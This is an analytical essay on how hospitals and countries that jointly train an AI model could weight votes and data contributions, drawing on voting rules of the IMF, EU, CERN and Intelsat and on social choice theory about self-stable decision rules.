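The board could take important decisions with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. The United States, with 40% of the votes, could block the first kind of majority by itself but needed three allies to block the second. A blocking minority therefore had to include at least four members, as it does in the EU.

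Small users also had some influence. Members that had invested too little for a board seat could combine their shares to get one, and a few regional groups of five or more members could have a seat regardless of their investment. Two other bodies gave each member one vote. The treaty gives each signatory one vote in one of them, the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought lists it as having weighted votes.

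If the hospitals applied Intelsat's cap to data-volume weights, Hospital A's weight would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and each of the others would gain 0.05. The weighted average firmness would fall from 0.655 to 0.57 and the median from 0.8 to 0.6. Hospital A would still have the most weight, but it would no longer have a majority and so could not set the median alone.

### The same rules for five hospitals

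The table shows the chance that each hospital's vote decides the outcome under rules modelled on these bodies. The last column gives the share of all possible vote combinations in which a proposal passes.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of population weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 85% of population weight, as at the IMF | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 9% |
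| Two-thirds of members, as at CERN | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 55% of members with 65% of population, as in the EU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 31% |
| The same, but no hospital can block alone | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 34% |
| Majority of data-volume weight, capped at 40% as at Intelsat | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 44% |

The EU's double threshold gives Hospital E some voting power, which it lacks in a simple population vote. It also gives Hospital C a veto, as a simple 60% threshold would. Adding a rule that no hospital can block a proposal alone removes that veto and increases every other hospital's power.

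If the consortium divided 5.502% of the weight equally, as the IMF does with its basic votes, and the rest by population, E would still never decide a majority vote. It could do so only if the equal part were more than about 29%. The weighted average would also barely change, rising from 0.416 to 0.418. The IMF's basic votes help countries with tiny economies, but E serves 6% of the people and is too large to gain much.

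Among these rules, the double threshold with a limit on lone vetoes seems best for a consortium whose members differ greatly in size. It requires broad support among both institutions and people, and no single hospital can pass or block anything. Its drawback is that about two-thirds of possible votes fail.

### Medical and drug-company networks

Hospitals that train models together rarely have rules this detailed. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney, 2026) lists the lack of shared models for accountability and decision-making as one of the main gaps when academic medical centres use federated learning.

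The framework draws on a US National Cancer Institute network, in which a "prime site" sets up the system and is responsible for the shared model. A committee with representatives from the hospitals approves the system and oversees the modelling. Each hospital controls access to its own data and sets its own privacy protections. A hospital can also refuse to let the prime site run custom code on the hospital's computers, but then hospital staff have to make the changes themselves.

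The framework contains no voting rule for the committee and no rule for how much each hospital's update should count in training. McWeeney suggests that the site with the most mature AI governance might lead model evaluation for the whole group. This is a kind of expertise weighting, but it applies to oversight, not to the training data.

An institution's share of the training weight can therefore differ greatly from its share of control. Suppose Hospital E were the prime site and the server used ordinary federated averaging. E would have 5% of the training weight, but its staff would choose the model, write the code and probably choose the averaging formula. Hospital A would have 60% of the weight but only one seat on the committee.

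Ten drug companies avoided part of this problem in MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022. They used federated learning to predict how candidate drug molecules would behave in laboratory tests. The companies trained most of the neural network together, but each kept a private final section that made predictions for its own tests, so they never had to decide whose answer everyone would use. Hospitals could similarly each choose their own level of firmness if they were willing to have five versions of the assistant.

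### Models shared between countries

Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America, launched in February 2026. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates it, with support from more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries. Marca Chile (2026), Chile's promotional body, counted more than 30 institutions and 60 specialists. The consortium would need to agree on a membership list before it could give each institution one vote.

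Latam-GPT's training data come to more than eight terabytes. Brazil and Mexico contributed most of the data, according to Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*. The money came mainly from CENIA and the Development Bank of Latin America, according to SpaceDaily, which puts the cost at $550,000. The model was built on Meta's Llama 3.1, as Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* explains.

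It is much less clear who decides how Latam-GPT behaves. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, but it gives no figures for individual institutions and no rule for settling disagreements about values. Euronews (2026) describes CENIA as a private corporation with public funding. CENIA presumably has the most control because it coordinates the project.

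Supplying text also gives an institution only limited influence over a model's manner. Latam-GPT's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists a version with "SFT" in its name. This usually stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model on examples of good answers. Whoever chose those examples probably did more to shape how firmly Latam-GPT gives advice than a library that supplied thousands of books. Countries can adapt the model further for their own use, so a dispute over the shared version may matter less than it would if everyone had to use the same assistant.

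Through Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, wants many partners to train a shared base model by federated learning. It plans from the start for each partner to be able to adapt the model to its own laws, languages and values. The project would review partners' updates before combining them, keep a history of them and be able to reverse any one of them (AI Alliance, *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, 2026).

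The workshop report doesn't specify vote shares, training weights or a rule for choosing the base model's values, and the project was still working out its governance when the report appeared. The review step could matter more than any later choice of weights, because rejecting a partner's update gives it a weight of zero. The idea of reviewers comes from open-source software, where a small group of maintainers often decides which changes to accept. Another aim in the report is to prevent "capture", in which a partner loses access because someone else changes strategy. Local copies protect partners against that but give them no say over the next version of the base model.

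*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a partnership of countries that can't match the United States or China alone. It warns that countries that depend on foreign models also import their builders' values. But it doesn't set vote shares or a rule for deciding whose values the partnership's own model would follow. It proposes rapid decisions, with oversight by the member states and considerable freedom for the project's leaders. That would give the leaders a lot of influence over the model's values unless the members set limits in advance.

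One proposal cites CERN as a precedent for contributions and suggests that members could supply money, computing power, data or staff and receive access in proportion. CERN's members also pay different amounts, but its results are open to all of them. If access to a model depended on contributions, poorer members might get less use from it even with an equal vote.

### A proposal with numbers

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific. It adapts Intelsat's structure to a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Votes would follow shares of ownership:

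| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding countries together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States could win every ordinary vote alone. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 1% from the reserved shares. Forethought concedes that the choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that the United States might not join on other terms.

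The proposal specifies who would set the model's values. Limits on the written principles the model has to follow would count as major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a change, even four small ones with about 7.5% of the ownership between them.

The two-thirds vote may be a much weaker safeguard than it appears, because the United States could reach two-thirds alone. Only countries can vote, and the project would sell the last 23% of shares in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with 52 of the 77 voting percentage points, or 67.5%. It would have the same share if companies bought the whole 23%. The other founders could then stop the United States only through the separate requirement for their agreement, which the draft treaty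 at the end of the proposal leaves out.

Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. This flaw would be easy to fix by basing the two-thirds threshold on all ownership, sold or not, and putting the founders' agreement into the treaty. But it shows how a rule about who may vote can defeat the purpose of a carefully chosen threshold.

### From voting bodies to trained models

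When a vote fails in the EU Council, the existing law usually stays in force. An AI model has no equally neutral fallback, because it has to answer the next question whether or not its owners agree. Suppose the hospitals adopt the EU's double threshold. Only A and B support the principle that the assistant should lean towards recommending one treatment, so it fails. C, D and E support the opposite principle, but they serve 60% of the people and need 65%, so it fails too. The assistant will still lean one way or the other, depending on how its original developers trained it.

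Blocking minorities therefore give power to whoever built the starting model. If a consortium's members deadlock on a question, a company like Meta could end up settling it without having a vote or even knowing about the dispute. A consortium that uses high thresholds should first agree on a fallback, such as the equally weighted average of 0.46.

Base shares and caps are easy to apply in training because they only change the weights on each contributor's data or updates. Thresholds are harder to apply because federated averaging doesn't accept or reject proposals, and every update with a positive weight moves the model a little. But a consortium could apply thresholds to decisions before and after training, such as which principles to adopt or whether to release a new version. For example, it might release a version only if three hospitals serving 65% of the people found it at least as good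 as the last one on their own test cases.

Voting bodies also negotiate before they vote. Most decisions under Intelsat's first agreement were unanimous, despite the American majority, and the permanent agreement required the board to seek unanimity before counting votes. During negotiation, members can concede on matters they care little about in return for something else. Training has no such stage, so the server multiplies A's update by 0.6 however much A's doctors care about a question. Unequal weights that cause little trouble in a voting body could therefore cause more in a model.

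Governments can also read the law they have passed, but a hospital that wins a vote on a principle has to test the assistant to find out whether it follows that principle. Testing requires access to the model and enough time before release. A small hospital might reasonably choose a guaranteed right to run those tests over a few more percentage points of the vote.

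## Who sets the weights, and whether one set must serve every question

If the five hospitals vote on which weighting scheme to use, they need weights for that vote. They could vote on those weights too, but that vote would also need weights. Buchanan and Tullock raised the general problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A group needs a rule for choosing its decision rule, and this regress has no obvious end.

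The regress matters in practice because the weights used in the first vote can decide which scheme wins. Suppose the developers set the assistant's firmness at the weighted average, and each hospital votes for the scheme whose result is closest to what it wants. Hospitals A and B then vote for weighting by data volume, which gives a firmness of 0.655, while C, D and E vote for weighting by population, which gives 0.416.

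| Weights used in the vote | For data volume | For population | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | 80% | 20% | Data volume |
| Equal | 40% | 60% | Population |
| Population | 40% | 60% | Population |
| Expertise | 57% | 43% | Data volume |

### Unanimity at the start

Buchanan and Tullock suggest requiring unanimity for the founding vote. If every hospital has to accept the weights before the project begins, the hospitals don't need weights for that vote. They might accept a rule that sometimes goes against them if they expect to gain from it over many decisions.

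Unanimity's main fault is the bargaining it encourages. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock explain that each party's consent is worth the whole gain from cooperation, because nothing happens without it. Each party therefore has a reason to hold out and hide what it would accept.

Their analysis assumes that members can't easily leave. Hospitals can leave, which helps those with good alternatives. Suppose A could build its own assistant and would join only if the shared one came within 0.2 of its preferred firmness. The others can't afford their own assistants and would accept any setting. Unanimous agreement is then possible only at 0.6 or above, although C, D and E, which serve 60% of the people, want 0.4 or less.

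Unanimity is harder to defend for later changes. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* reports that critics complain unanimity gives too much power to whoever likes the existing arrangement. If the consortium started with weights based on data volume, A could block any change to them forever. The hospitals could instead agree that the weights expire after three years, though they would then have to bargain again.

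They could also give up their vetoes over later changes. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) points out that members of a voluntary association would still have a kind of veto, because they could leave if a change was bad enough. Being able to leave protects A better than E and does little for patients who can't choose their hospital.

### Rules that would choose themselves

Another way to stop the regress is to look for a rule that members, voting under it, wouldn't replace. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call such a rule self-stable. In the vote above, data-volume and population weights are each self-stable against the other three schemes, while equal and expertise weights aren't. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* treats a rule as inconsistent if it doesn't choose itself, since the reasoning behind it then counts against using it.

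Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, who could be hospitals with one vote each. A, B and C expect to support half of all proposed changes, D three eighths and E three sixteenths. A, B and C each want a change to require two votes, D wants three and E wants four, because those requirements give each voter the best chance of getting its way.

No voting requirement lasts among the five hospitals. If a change needs three votes, hospitals A, B and C can lower the requirement to two, and D and E can then raise it back to three. If a change needs four votes, A, B, C and D can lower the requirement to three. All five hospitals would abandon a requirement of one or five.

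A separate rule for amendments solves this. Barberà and Jackson prove that simple majority rule is always self-stable if only a unanimous vote can change it. Majority rule gives the members the highest total chance of getting their way, so switching to any other requirement would leave at least one member worse off, and that member would vote against the change.

Requiring unanimous agreement to change the weights would protect unfair weights as much as fair ones. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a theorem that every weighted majority rule maximises some weighted sum of how often members get their way. No change can make every member better off, because that would raise a sum already at its maximum. At least one member would therefore always object to replacing any set of weights, including weights based on data volume.

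*On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2016) found that only a few weighted voting rules are stable without a separate rule for amending them. Almost all of the stable ones give some member a veto, according to *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025).

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, sets a harder test, in which a rule must survive whatever shared expectations the members have about future votes. Even if indifferent members always keep the current rule, only three kinds of weighted rule pass:

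- One member decides everything.
- Three members decide by majority, and the others have no power.
- One member has a veto but needs a partner to pass anything.

Of the four schemes, only data volume passes, because it lets A decide alone. Stability is therefore a poor guide to fairness.

Institutions that look ahead can keep better rules in place. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, stress that today's decisions determine who has power over tomorrow's. Suppose the hospitals use expertise weights. A and B could switch to data volume, which would move the assistant from 0.53 to 0.655, slightly closer to B's preferred 0.6. But A could then give itself all the weight and move the assistant to 0.8. If B foresees this, it will vote against the switch. Gafni checked all 1,683 weighted rules for five voters and found that more rules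 were stable when voters had foresight, including some that served them better overall.

Someone could still ask who may amend the amendment rule. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* describes work by Kultti and Miettinen on chains of rules in which each rule governs changes to the one before. In stable chains, the same rule generally repeats from the second level on, so two levels are usually enough. Gafni raises the more practical worry that ordinary votes, which control budgets and appointments, can make the higher rule "a dead letter". For example, a majority of the hospitals could appoint engineers who change how often the server samples each hospital, which would change the effective weights without an amendment.

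### Choosing without knowing your position

The hospitals could instead choose weights without knowing who they would be, behind what Rawls called the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi reasoned the same way but reached a different conclusion from Rawls.

Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone, who would want the highest average welfare. If welfare falls with the square of the distance from a person's preferred firmness, that chooser would pick the population weights, which give a setting of 0.416. Rawls thought people who didn't know their chances would protect the worst position. If the worst position is that of the hospital furthest from its preferred setting, they would pick the minimax weights, which give a setting of 0.5.

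Harsanyi's answer also depends on who is behind the veil. A chooser who could be any hospital, instead of any patient, would choose equal weights and 0.46. So the hospitals must settle much of their dispute before they can use the veil.

The agreement also has to last after the hospitals learn their positions, and Barberà and Jackson note that only self-stable rules would. If the hospitals chose equal weights behind the veil, C, D and E would later have the votes to switch to population weights.

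### An outside authority

A health ministry or an arbitrator could set the weights. Buchanan and Tullock accept that leaving everything to one decision-maker takes the least effort, since the members no longer have to bargain. But the members would be exposed to that decision-maker's mistakes and interests. A ministry that pays for operations might favour weights that produce a cautious assistant.

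Somebody also has to choose the authority. Bachmann and colleagues want questions about stakeholders' weights decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. But the hospitals would face the same weighting problem when they allocated the council's seats. If they drew 30 patients at random from everyone served, about 13 would come from C and 2 from E, whereas equal allocation would give each hospital six seats. A council of patients would probably still be a better judge than the hospitals' managers, because patients have less reason to care which institution gets the most weight.

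### Different weights for different questions

The choice of weights matters less if the hospitals use different weights for different questions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who want people with more at stake to have more power, set the weights separately for each decision. They also hold that people with no stake in a question should have no formal say in it, so local communities should control purely local matters. Together with the use of expertise weights for factual questions, their view suggests the following division.

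| Setting | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two drugs interact dangerously | All five hospitals, weighted by accuracy | "Yes" if A and B say yes and the others say no |
| How firmly to recommend treatment | All five hospitals, weighted by population | 0.416 |
| Which chaplaincy services to mention | Each hospital for itself | Five different lists |

Expertise weights suit the drug question because it has a right answer, and population weights suit firmness because people disagree about how much to value it. Each hospital's list of chaplains affects almost nobody outside that hospital. If the developers weighted the chaplaincy records by data volume when pooling them, patients at C might be told about services that only A provides.

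The same argument can be used to justify individual as well as local control. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend individual rights by arguing that people should control matters in which only they have a stake. The assistant could therefore let patients decide whether to hear about chaplains and ask how firm they want its advice to be, leaving the pooled setting only as a default.

### A shared model with local parts

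Developers can build this division into the assistant. Like the drug companies in MELLODDY, the hospitals can train most of the model together, and each can keep a small part that it trains only on its own records. Some local matters need no training, such as the current list of chaplains, which the assistant can look up when a patient asks.

Local parts remove much of the conflict over weights because, as Donahue and Kleinberg point out, one contributor's choice of weights doesn't restrict another's. The hospitals can still learn from one another where data are scarce. Suppose they have 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 records on a rare condition, with the same noise and disagreement as in the earlier example. By Donahue and Kleinberg's formula, D, with 5 records, should put 57% of the weight on its own records and 43% on the others', while A, with 60, should put 94% on its own.

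The shared part still needs weights. They matter most to hospitals with few records or engineers, because those hospitals can adapt the assistant only a little and its behaviour stays close to the shared default.

### Who sorts the questions?

Using different weights for different questions gives power to whoever sorts the questions. Expertise weights give 0.53 if the consortium treats firmness as a medical question, while population weights give 0.416 if it treats firmness as a contested value. A would naturally call it medical. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can cite technical requirements to disregard public opinion, even on technical choices whose consequences the public could reasonably debate.

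California's school bonds show how much it matters which voting rule applies to which question. Until 2000, these bonds needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement by ballot proposition. Barberà and Jackson describe how Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have met even the new threshold.

Whoever controls the order of votes can also gain power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a result showing that, when decisions have several dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from one outcome to almost any other. The hospitals would face such a decision if they voted, with one vote each, on how to divide 100 hours of engineers' time each month.

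| | A | B | C | D | E | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| After the first vote | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 | A, B, C |
| After the second vote | 80 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | A, D, E |

Both proposals pass by three votes to two, but four of the five hospitals end up worse off than when they started. A consortium should therefore let every member propose changes and challenge how a question has been classified. It could also require a double threshold to reclassify a question.

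Many questions don't fit entirely in one category. When A and B say that two drugs interact dangerously and the others disagree, the hospitals' accuracies imply a 64% chance that A and B are right. If the votes were reversed, the chance of a dangerous interaction would be 36%. The assistant should arguably still warn the doctor, because someone who thinks a missed interaction is four times as bad as a false alarm should want a warning whenever the chance is above 20%. The hospitals could use expertise weights to estimate the probability and population weights to set the threshold for a warning.

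### When separate decisions add up badly

Sensible weights for each question can still produce a package of decisions that most contributors reject. Suppose the hospitals vote on three proposals and use different weights for each.

| Proposal | Weights | In favour | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about a disputed drug interaction | Expertise | A, B | 57% |
| Ask patients about end-of-life wishes unprompted | Population | A, C | 60% |
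| Update the assistant every month | Equal | A, D, E | 60% |

All three proposals pass. A gets everything it wants, and each of the other hospitals loses two votes out of three. If B, C, D and E care equally about the three questions, they would all prefer rejecting all three proposals to passing them all. In a single vote between those two options, rejection would win with 64% of the expertise weight, 83% of the population weight or 80% of the equal votes.

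The problem is less serious if the hospitals accept the drug vote as the best available evidence, because they then lose nothing by being outvoted on it. Only B would still have lost every other vote.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe an even worse case, in which everyone prefers the opposite package. They propose weighting votes by stakes to avoid such results, but stakes are hard to measure. A final vote on the whole package would at least reveal the problem, provided the hospitals had agreed what would happen if the package was rejected.

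### What has to be the same everywhere

Some behaviour can't vary between hospitals. If a patient is treated at both A and D, it could be dangerous for a drug warning to appear at only one. The hospitals also need common rules about who can see a patient's records, since a lax rule at one could expose information that came from another.

Common rules may also have to protect patients from their own hospital. Hospital E could leave a minority religion's chaplain off its list, and patients of that religion would have no remedy under local control. The consortium could require every hospital to list all the services it offers, but that rule would bind all five hospitals, so they would need weights to vote on it.
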